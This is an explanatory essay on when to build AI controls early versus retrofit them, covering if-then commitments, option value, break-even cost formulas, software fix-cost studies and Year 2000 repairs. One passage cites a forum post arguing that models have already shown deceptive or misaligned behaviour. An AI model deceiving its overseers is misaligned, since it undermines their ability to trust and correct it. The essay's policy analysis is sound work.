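The best-known version of this idea for frontier models is the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes its general form, in which a developer commits to having protections Y in place if its AI model has capability X, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He is married to the president of Anthropic, which was among the first companies to publish such a policy.

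Karnofsky's main example of what he calls a tripwire is a model's ability to guide a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and asks whether the model would give that person more than, say, a 10% chance of success. If it would, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such help, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

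Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because volunteers would have to make real weapons. Most developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer that makes the protections compulsory once tests show a model is getting close to the tripwire.

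People who disagree about AI risk can accept the same commitment, because those who expect the capability soon will expect protections soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. Developers can also plan backward from the date they expect to reach a tripwire, which helps with slow work such as securing model weights. A follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six capabilities that might serve as tripwires.

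Karnofsky thinks the approach is a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing problems and reacting to them may work better. Unfair rejections by hiring software build up this way. The employer's 0.8 condition can still work, but only if the log keeps providing figures and someone checks them.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, want governments to require developers to collect such evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason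 not to postpone process rules, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and regular reporting on how people use a model after its release. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had fully adopted regular usage reporting.

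Companies may avoid keeping such records unless required to, even when the records cost almost nothing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later implicate the company in court. A legal duty to document risks would remove the advantage of not writing them down.

The distinction also affects how much harm a badly aimed rule can do. When a training-computation threshold like the one Raposo criticised catches a model by mistake, a registration requirement only makes the company fill in some unnecessary forms, while a ban could keep a useful product off the market. Casper and colleagues call the risk of extra paperwork "practically negligible". That is reasonable for the frontier developers that most of their measures cover, but less so for a start-up, because paperwork is the kind of fixed cost that Thierer worries about.

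Critics of process rules also fear that the records will lead to stricter regulation or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues agree this could happen but reply that the evidence would first have to persuade lawmakers.

### Triggers that people miss or ignore

Preparing early and deciding later fails if nobody notices that the condition has been met, or if those in charge notice but don't act. A model that seems harmless in tests may be more capable with different prompts, further training or extra tools. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Developers may also be testing for the wrong dangers, though some protections, such as securing model weights, would help against many dangers.

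*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers have already met conditions that would once have seemed alarming. Its example is a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and the post calls on companies to pause now.

No company broke a promise, because none had made one, and it is easy in hindsight to pick conditions that models have met. But the example shows how a result that sounds alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time it arrives, when companies have products to sell.

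Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. He thinks the approach will eventually need regulation and qualified outside auditors. He also describes an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitment if a rival without one is close to building a more capable model. The clause keeps careful companies from falling behind, but it releases them from their commitments when competition is strongest.

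### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a way to measure what people gain by deciding later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed it for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. A landowner can preserve or develop a piece of land, and can't undo development. At the start of the second period the landowner learns what each choice is worth. If E means the average over all possible outcomes, then:

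option value = E[the better choice in each outcome] − the better of E[preserving] and E[developing]

Suppose preserving a valley is worth $50 million in the second period, and developing it is worth either $100 million or $20 million, with equal chances. An owner who has to choose before learning which develops the valley and expects $60 million. If the owner can wait to find out, they develop it only if development is worth $100 million, and expect $75 million, the average of $100 million and $50 million. The option value is the difference, $15 million. It cannot be negative, because the owner can always ignore the information.

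Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment. A company that builds a factory can't recover the cost if prices fall, so it may do better to wait a year even when the factory looks profitable today. Fisher argued that this option value is equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that the two measure different things. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning if the owner preserves the land for now, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from waiting. If developing the valley immediately would also earn $10 million in the first period, the information is still worth $15 million, but waiting gains the owner only $5 million.

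Option value can favour either waiting or acting early. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's cost can be irreversible, and so can the loss of the benefits it would protect. Waiting avoids spending money on an unnecessary control, which cannot be recovered, but it also risks a stolen model or missing record that may be impossible to recover. Preparatory measures also have a cost, but they keep open the option of adding a control later at a reasonable price.

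### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. People learn about the danger simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

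When the possible damage is large, an industry should adopt the new technology only if the extra output it gains each year is more than:

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss from being unable to switch back

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate of disasters if it is, and *η* is the probability that the industry can't switch back. A preparatory measure that keeps the old way of working available reduces *η*, so the industry can safely adopt the technology sooner.

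In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

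This counterintuitive result arises because a technology that improves faster can also do more damage. More of its benefits also lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. Companies would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that differ by industry or, where those aren't practical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

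The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. They chose the 20% figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They note that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Gans developed the case for deploying first partly as a reply to this model, since people learn nothing by waiting if harms appear only through use. If society can't reverse adoption, it should hold back somewhat when it expects the benefits to outweigh the harms, in case it is wrong. If it is moderately pessimistic, it may want to adopt a little to find out whether its pessimism is justified.

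Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that developers may be more optimistic than everyone else, and that regulators can't observe what developers really believe. Taxes on expected harm then fail, because the regulator doesn't know how each developer will respond. Under the best policy in their model, the regulator first either allows a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the system. They compare this with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group first. They note that a trial leaves some uncertainty, since some effects take longer to appear.

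### When building early is cheaper

The choice facing a single organisation is easier to calculate. Suppose a control costs *C* if the organisation builds it at the start, and *kC* if it adds the control *T* years later. It will turn out to need the control with probability *p*. Money spent later counts for less today, at a discount rate of *r* a year. Leaving out harm, the two costs are:

building early = *C*

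waiting = *p* × *kC* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T*

Setting these equal and solving for *k* gives the break-even point. Building early is cheaper when:

*k* > (1 + *r*)^*T* ÷ *p*

As an illustration, suppose the control costs $1 million to build at the start, the employer has a 50% chance of needing it, the discount rate is 5% and the delay is three years. The break-even *k* is then 1.158 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.3. If retrofitting costs three times as much as building early, waiting costs about $1.30 million on average, so building early is cheaper. If retrofitting costs one and a half times as much, waiting is cheaper, at about $0.65 million on average.

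An early design can also turn out to be wrong, as New York's changing bias test suggests. Suppose the employer's early control has a 30% chance of being useless, in which case the employer would have to retrofit a new one at *k* = 3 if it needed a control. Building early then costs $1 million plus 30% of $1.30 million, or about $1.39 million, which is slightly more than waiting. The break-even *k* rises from 2.3 to 3.3. Treating a flawed control as useless is harsh, since an employer could probably reuse some of it.

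Suppose a preparatory measure costs $0.2 million and keeps the later cost of the control at *C*. The employer pays the $0.2 million for certain and has a 50% chance of paying $1 million in three years, for an expected total of about $0.63 million. This is much cheaper than building early, and cheaper than waiting whenever *k* is above about 1.5. But if the employer is more than 93% sure it will need the control, it should build it at once.

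The result depends heavily on how well the preparation works. If it only reduces *k* from 3 to 2, the total is $1.06 million, and building early is slightly cheaper. A log can save an employer from reconstructing records, but it won't make a biased model cheaper to retrain.

### Adding harm and incomplete retrofits

Interim harm makes waiting more expensive. If it amounts to *H* in today's money when the control turns out to be needed, waiting costs an extra *pH*. At *k* = 1.5, interim harm above about $0.70 million makes building early cheaper than waiting, assuming the early control would have prevented all of it.

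Preparing doesn't prevent this harm either, unless it helps the employer act sooner. With an interim harm of $1 million, preparing costs $1.13 million in total, which is more than building early costs. If the log helps the employer find and fix the problem in time to avoid half the harm, the total falls to $0.88 million.

A retrofit that misses some systems doesn't prevent all the later harm. If *s* is the retrofit's completeness and *L* is the later harm that would occur with no control, the gaps add *p*(1 − *s*)*L* to the cost. Suppose the retrofit covers 60% of the places that need it, harm is spread evenly across them, *p* is 0.5, and *L* is $2 million. The gaps then add $0.4 million. An inventory made at the start could avoid that cost by showing where to install the control.

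| Assumptions | Build early ($m) | Wait ($m) | Prepare ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 3 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| *k* = 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| *k* = 3, 30% chance of a wrong early design | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| *k* = 1.5, $1m interim harm | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| *k* = 1.5, $1m interim harm, halved by preparation | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| *k* = 1.5, later control covers only 60% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

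The preparation figures also assume that the employer notices the trigger and acts on it. If the employer doesn't, it saves the cost of the control, but the later harm continues. When that harm is $2 million, preparing remains cheaper than building early unless the trigger fails about 65% of the time. When the harm is $10 million, building early becomes cheaper at a failure rate of just over 8%. For a possible catastrophe, even a small chance of missing the trigger can therefore justify building the control in advance.

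Running costs favor waiting, because an employer that builds early operates the control for three extra years, which adds about $0.27 million at $100,000 a year.

The discount rate matters little over three years, since doubling it to 10% raises the break-even *k* only from 2.3 to 2.7. The disputed inputs are *k*, *p*, completeness, interim harm and the chance of a wrong early design. If the chance of needing the control is 20%, building early is worthwhile only when *k* is above 5.8, but that threshold falls to 1.3 if the chance is 90%. Past projects can provide evidence about *k* and completeness, and the EU's experience with its AI Act provides some about design error. They are less help in estimating *p* for a harm that has never happened.

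## Does a fix cost more the longer it waits?

Software engineers have studied the cost of late changes since the 1970s, and they most often quote a ratio of 100 to 1. If *k* were 100, the employer in the break-even example should build its control early even with a 1.2% chance of needing it, but if *k* were 1.5, the chance would have to be above 77%. Because the break-even chance varies so much with *k*, it matters where the 100 to 1 ratio comes from and whether it describes anything like a retrofit.

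### The source of the 100-to-1 ratio

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the US defence contractor TRW, first reported in 1976 that software errors cost more to fix the later they are found, and made the finding famous in a 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) plotted the cost of fixing an error against the stage at which it was found, from the first list of requirements to everyday operation, using results from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about a hundredfold on large projects and less steeply on small ones.

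Boehm attributes the rising cost to the other work that comes to depend on a mistake. If programmers misunderstand a requirement and find out only during testing, they have already written a design, code, manuals and training material based on the misunderstanding. They then have to rework all of it and test it again.

The claim later became more modest. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, and said they had added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio nearer 5 to 1. The ratio can also be much lower than 100 to 1 for large systems if their designers divide them into small, self-contained modules, because most fixes then stay inside one module.

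Boehm and Basili also estimated the cost of building software carefully from the start. In data from 161 projects, highly dependable software cost about 50% more per instruction to develop than less dependable software, but it was cheaper to maintain. If maintenance makes up 70% of the lifetime cost, the two cost about the same overall.

There is less evidence for the ratio than its fame suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the citations and found that nearly all led to Boehm's textbook or related work. They identified only nine sources with real project data, including the four behind Boehm's curve. The data points for those four were never published, and for two of them it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours or money. One NASA paper listed nine "studies" of the ratio, but four were made-up examples and only one, Boehm's book,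 had data behind it.

*An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio for an even higher ratio of 50 to 200. The ratio may still have been right for the large systems of the time. At a later workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, again without raw data. But NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

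### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, mostly in the United States and Mexico. The teams built banking systems, shopping sites, medical devices and other products. Developers logged their working time to the minute and recorded about 47,000 defects, noting the phase in which each defect entered the project and the phase in which someone removed it. The study measured delay as the gap between those two phases, not in days. It measured cost as:

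time to fix a defect = time spent on the review or test that removed it ÷ number of defects removed there

This includes the time to notice the problem, repair it and check the repair.

Late fixes usually took only slightly longer, if at all. A design error took a median of 11 minutes to remove in a design review, 13 minutes in system testing and 14 minutes in acceptance testing, when users try the product. An error in the requirements took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 in system testing, but the times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. Only planning errors showed a statistically significant rise, from 8 minutes when developers reviewed the requirements to 24 minutes when they tested individual units of code. Even at the 90th percentile of fix times, a delay at most tripled the time.

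The results may not hold for large or badly run projects. The median project lasted two months and had a team of six. Every team used the Team Software Process, a method that aims to catch errors early. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that developed it. Menzies and colleagues didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

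More importantly for retrofits, the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases even before delivery, so the lack of such increases in their own data counts against the whole curve. This is a good argument against treating 100 to 1 as a law of software, but they did not measure what a fix costs once customers are using the product.

### Why a retrofit is a different job

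Developers who fix a defect before release generally know what the software was supposed to do, and nobody outside the project relies on it yet. An organisation that retrofits a missing control still has to decide what the control should do, and it must handle the search, retraining and correction of past decisions as well as the programming. The Year 2000 repairs are a closer comparison because they changed software in daily use, and their costs also grew.

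The software itself is much easier to change after release than it was in the 1970s. Menzies and colleagues mention that Facebook could release a complete new version of its software every day in 30 minutes. A provider with a similar release process could add a simple decision log to a running product for little more than it would have cost at the start.

They also accept that early decisions about a system's basic structure may still be too expensive to change. If the hiring software never gave each application a permanent number, for example, the new log can't be used to match a score to the interview it led to. Engineers then have to change the scoring software, the booking program and the stored records before the log is much use.

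The retrofit multiple can therefore be high even if late programming costs hardly more than early programming. Suppose a control would have cost $100,000 at the start, with $60,000 for engineering and $40,000 for training and testing. Two years later, the engineering costs 1.2 times as much, or $72,000, and the training and testing still cost $40,000. The employer also spends $100,000 on finding every use of the system and reconstructing records, work that the defect studies never measured. The total is $212,000, so *k* is about 2.1, and that extra work accounts for $100,000 of the $112,000 increase.

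### The claim of three to five times

ViitorCloud, a company that sells AI governance services, says that adding controls to an AI system after launch costs three to five times as much as planning them during design. Vishal Shukla, its vice president of technology, says the figure comes from "the engagements I have worked on".

Shukla describes one of these. A mid-sized lender had three AI models in use, which helped with credit decisions, flagged unusual transactions and sorted customers' documents. None had a saved test set, a documented approval or a limit on how far its performance could drift before someone stepped in. The team traced the training data through old code records, reran fairness tests on data that had since changed, and documented approvals after the fact, although the staff responsible for those decisions nearly a year before no longer worked there. This took "the better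 part of a quarter", whereas Shukla estimates that planning the same controls at the start would have added about three weeks.

If "the better part of a quarter" means between 7 and 13 weeks, the ratio is between 2.3 and 4.3, which roughly fits the claim. But the ratio compares calendar time, not costs, and the three weeks are an estimate for a hypothetical case. ViitorCloud published no list of engagements, no budgets and no method. Its clients are unlikely to be typical, since a company that adds controls without trouble has less reason to hire a consultant. The firm also benefits if readers believe that waiting is expensive.

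The example is still useful for showing where the money goes. The lender spent its time largely on evidence it could have saved cheaply, such as test sets and approvals, which supports preparing early more than building every control early. Some of the work also remained undone because, as Shukla points out, a test in month twelve can't prove that a model was safe in month one. The lender therefore paid more for less complete records.

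The table below shows how much the choice of ratio matters. It uses the earlier assumptions of a three-year delay and a 5% discount rate, and leaves out harm.

| Source | Late cost ÷ early cost | What it compares | Chance of need above which building early is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and Basili, large systems | Often 100 | Fixing a problem after delivery or during design | 1.2% |
| Boehm and Basili, small noncritical systems | About 5 | The same | 23% |
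| ViitorCloud | 3 to 5 | Adding AI controls after launch or during design | 23% to 39% |
| Menzies and colleagues, planning errors | 3 | Removing an error in unit testing or requirements review | 39% |
| Menzies and colleagues, design errors | 1.2 | Removing an error in system testing or design review | 98% |

Only ViitorCloud's figure describes AI controls, and it has the weakest evidence. A cost multiple of about 2 to 5 seems a reasonable guess for a control that touches several systems and needs some old records. For a self-contained software change, the multiple could be close to 1.

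### Whether AI is making retrofits cheaper

All these ratios come from work that people did mostly by hand. AI can now do much of the programming, and some of the most expensive kinds of checking have become far cheaper.

Formal verification is the clearest case of a fix that has become easier with time. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and a computer checks every step. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases patched them before proving anything.

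*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs don't crash on inputs below 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. The proofs are retrofits, since people had written and used the libraries long before. The test programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. A proof covers every input within the size limit, including those that such testing never tries.

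The comparison with seL4 therefore doesn't give a price ratio. The seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it won't crash. A hiring system could be proven not to crash and still reject people unfairly. RISC-V chips are also much less common than the x86 chips in most servers and office computers, although that gap is closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two security firms believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which they produced using frontier models guided by human experts.

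People still have to say what the software should do. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which staff reviewed over dozens of rounds. A proof can't show that a formal statement matches what its author meant, so someone has to check by reading it, which may mean a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol. Writing proofs faster doesn't help with defining a requirement like "the score is fair," which is much harder to define than a manageable one like "a reviewer can overrule the score."

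AI systems also need audits of how they behave in use. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned technical requirements of the EU's AI Act into 43 automatic checks that run before each update and while the system operates. They tested the checks on two company systems, a financial advice chatbot and a marketing text generator, and compared the results with an audit by lawyers and engineers. The checks found every problem the experts had found, eight in the chatbot and four in the text generator. The work of auditing the chatbot fell from 72 hours to 18.

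Of those 18 hours, people spent 14 reviewing the failures that the checks had flagged. Automation removed most of the work of collecting evidence, so automating the rest can save at most another four hours. Paul and Nandy do not give the cost of writing the 43 checks and connecting them to a company's systems. They also leave out organisational duties such as quality management and registration, and they tested only two systems.

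Most importantly, the measured costs cover only finding problems, not fixing them. Staff had reviewed only 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and a contractor had supplied a third of its fine-tuning examples with no record of quality checks. An automatic check can find both problems in minutes, but the company still has to pay more reviewers and may have to replace 14,000 training examples. If the audit makes up a tenth of a retrofit's cost, cutting the audit's cost by 75% lowers the total by only 7.5%.

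### What cheaper work does to the break-even point

Cheaper programming lowers the ratio *k* only if AI cuts the cost of late work by a larger proportion than the cost of early work, for example by reading old code that nobody remembers or searching a company's software for uses of a model. If AI halves the cost of a control both at the start and three years later, *k* stays the same.

Waiting can become more attractive even if *k* doesn't change, because an organisation that waits pays future prices. Let *g* be the fraction by which the price of the work falls each year, and let *k* be the multiple at today's prices. Building early is then cheaper when:

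*k* > (1 + *r*)^*T* ÷ (*p* × (1 − *g*)^*T*)

With the earlier assumptions (a three-year delay, a 5% discount rate and a 50% chance of needing the control), the break-even *k* was 2.3. If the work gets 20% cheaper each year, the break-even *k* rises to 4.5. If only half of the work gets cheaper, because the rest is tasks such as training recruiters and contacting applicants, it rises only to 3.1. These rates are invented, but falling prices can weaken the case for building early even if the older studies were correct.

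Recent measurements give some idea of how quickly AI is improving at this work. METR, the evaluator that helped develop if-then commitments, estimates models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

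The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI is improving fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and only part of a retrofit consists of such tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding a log and testing the programs connected to it should therefore get cheaper sooner than deciding when a recruiter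 ought to overrule a score.

### More systems and faster changes

The total cost also depends on how many systems need controls. An organisation that goes from one chatbot like Paul and Nandy's to four is back at 72 hours of audit work, even with the automatic checks. If the cost of each retrofit falls by 20% a year while the number of systems grows by 50% a year, total spending still rises by 20% a year.

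Systems also change after launch. In Paul and Nandy's example, three updates to the chatbot's document collection over six weeks raised its rate of made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model stayed the same. Staff had also edited the chatbot's instructions three times in eight weeks without a compliance review. A control checked once a year would miss most of these changes. The automatic checks add about 45 minutes to each update, which makes frequent testing practical.

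The models inside deployed systems change quickly too. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a deployer that always uses the newest model could be running a very different one at each annual audit. The pace may also be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it as finding that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

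When models change quickly, waiting is riskier because the organisation accumulates more versions that nobody tested or recorded. Some early controls also become worse value, such as a filter tuned to one model that has to be rebuilt for the next. Falling prices and rapid model changes are both reasons to pay for records early and leave model-specific controls until later, if the harm in the meantime is small.

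### The data that would settle the multiple

To measure *k* properly, researchers need pairs of similar systems that received the same control, one at design and the other after people had come to depend on the system. A provider with hundreds of customers could supply such pairs. When it introduces a decision log, new customers get the log at installation, while existing customers have to add it to software already in use. Comparing customers of similar size would give a much better estimate than asking consultants what an early control might have cost.

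For each system, the researchers would separately record one-off costs, running costs, lost performance and harm done before the fix, as well as how complete the control is. The system's age, the number of programs connected to it and the use of AI tools would help explain why late fixes cost relatively more in some systems than in others.

A fair sample would include retrofits that organisations abandoned and systems they switched off instead of retrofitting. If it included only completed projects, the estimate of *k* would be too low. The researchers would also have to allow for organisations choosing to build controls early where doing so is cheap. To estimate *p*, they would also need to follow systems without the control, including those that never needed it.

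A handful of pairs wouldn't be enough. In the 171 projects, the gap between the faster and slower quarters of fixes was usually larger than the median time, and retrofits probably vary at least as much. Collecting the data need not take much time. Menzies and colleagues cite an estimate that tracking time, defects and tasks took less than 3% of a developer's working time. But organisations would have to start when they first design a system, because otherwise the early cost is a guess, like the three weeks in ViitorCloud's example.

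## Year 2000 repairs: a late fix that was largely finished

In the second half of the 1990s, organisations around the world retrofitted software they used every day so that it would keep working after 31 December 1999. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The repairs started late and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost all important systems kept working, and people still disagree about how much of that was due to the repairs.

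### Why programmers left out two digits

A program that stored 1974 as 74 worked as long as all its dates fell in the same century, but it failed when it compared dates on either side of 2000. To find the length of a loan running from 1998 to 2005, it subtracted 98 from 5 and got minus 93 years instead of seven. Some computers rejected credit cards due to expire in 2000 because they treated them as almost a century out of date.

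Programmers knew about the fault, but memory was expensive. A byte of memory in an IBM computer of the early 1960s cost about $1, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. By 1999, $1 bought about a million bytes. If each digit took one byte, leaving the "19" out of 10,000 dates saved $20,000 in the early 1960s but only two cents in 1999. Programmers also entered data on punch cards that held just 80 characters, and nobody expected the programs to last until 2000.

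The break-even formula suggests that the shortcut was often reasonable. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1 saved in 1965 was worth about $5.50 in 2000. Even if a program was certain to last that long, leaving out the digits was worthwhile unless the repair cost more than 5.5 times the saving. If the program had a one-in-five chance of lasting, that threshold rose to about 28 times the saving.

As memory became cheaper, two-digit years saved less money, but most programmers kept them because new software had to exchange data with old software. One exception was Multics, an early operating system whose designers recognised the problem in 1965 and designed around it (Neumann, 2020, *Y2K Redux*). For most organisations, the best time to change was probably later, once memory was cheap but before they had built another generation of software on the old format.

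In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at the University of Cambridge, recalls a bank that was replacing its accounting system with an American software package in 1986. Anderson's manager warned that the package used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999, when customers opened deposits that ran into 2000. The board had already approved the project, and the bank refused to change its plan.

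The bank made thousands of small changes to the package to suit its staff. When it later needed a version that could handle the year 2000, it had to remove most of those changes before installing it. The fault was no bigger than in 1986, but the bank had built much more on top of it.

### From inventory to contingency plan

Organisations first had to find every computer and device that used dates. The Senate committee noted in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that many discovered their inventories were wrong or that they had none. At Cambridge, more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges listed their systems and marked the essential ones. They then tested each system or, where testing was impossible or risky, asked the supplier whether it would work.

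Suppliers were often little help. Anderson complained that their letters seemed to come from lawyers and gave no firm assurances. Hospitals all over Britain wrote separately to the same equipment makers and got the same evasive answers. In the United States, Congress passed a law in October 1998 that limited the liability of companies for good-faith statements about their readiness, so that they would share more of what they knew.

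Most of Cambridge's systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed their dates reset in January. Some faults didn't matter. One heart monitor would print the wrong date on its tapes, but doctors read the tapes straight away and filed only their reports. Suppliers provided software patches for the expensive equipment, such as scanners. The university had to replace a few other devices, including radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three intruder alarms.

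Repairing business software was harder. The committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs worldwide, in more than 500 programming languages, so no single tool could fix them all. Programmers also had to test the repaired software, because a change in one place often causes a new fault elsewhere. An organisation whose own systems worked could still fail if its suppliers' systems failed, so telephone companies checked on the power industry and banks checked on the telephone companies.

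The last step was to plan for whatever the repairs had missed. Cambridge had tried to replace its central accounting system, but the project ran late, so staff patched the old one. Some departments had been counting on the replacement and were left with faulty systems of their own. Anderson wasn't very worried, because a department could run two copies of its old system for a while, one for orders from 1999 and one for orders from 2000. If an electronic door-entry system failed, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

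Many organisations began too late to do all of this. In its full 1999 report, the Senate committee described them as practising "triage", repairing what they needed to survive and leaving long-term solutions for later.

### Expanding dates or windowing

The thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. Programmers had to convert the stored data and change every program that read it, including programs at other organisations that received the same files. Any program that still read the year as two digits could misread everything after the date in the record.

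The quicker repair, windowing, left the data alone. As ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) explains, programmers inserted a short routine wherever a program used a date, and the routine worked out the century from a chosen pivot year. If *y* is the stored two-digit year and *P* is the pivot:

year = 2000 + *y* if *y* is less than *P*, and 1900 + *y* otherwise

With a pivot of 20, the program reads 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920. It can handle any date from 1920 to 2019, but the original fault returns on 1 January 2020. An insurance policy running from 2019 to 2020 then appears to end 99 years before it starts.

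A later pivot delays the failure but causes more past dates to be misread. With a pivot of 50, the program works until the end of 2049, but it reads a pensioner's birth year of 1935 as 2035. Two systems with different pivots can also disagree. If one sends the other a loan that matures in "30", the year may be 2030 in the first system and 1930 in the second. The Senate committee warned about both the pivot year and mismatched pivots.

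Officials quoted in Route Fifty's *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (1999) called windowing "more of a Band-Aid", used mostly by organisations that had no time to rewrite their code. Much like programmers in the 1960s, banks that used windowing expected to replace the systems within a couple of decades, according to Computer Weekly's *Has Y2K windowing been addressed by banks or is Y2.02K a risk?* (2019).

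Some of those systems were still running in 2020. Aite-Novarica's *Considering the Y2K Problem—Again* (2020) describes a large insurer whose first bills that year treated 2020 as 1920, and calls this "not a fatal flaw".

New York's parking meters stopped accepting cards that January, and city workers had to update 14,000 meters by hand. News reports also blamed windowing for this failure, but the cause may have been different. Mott (2020), in *Y2K20?*, reports that the company behind the meters had not updated an anti-fraud setting. Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, points out that the payments reportedly failed on 2 January, a day later than a windowing fault would suggest.

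Newer software had a similar weakness. Splunk, which many companies use to store and search computer logs, recognised two-digit years only up to 19. According to Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, copies without the update could put the wrong time on new records, and nobody could correct them afterwards. Customers had to install the update and load the original data again, so the error would have been permanent for any customer who had not kept the originals.

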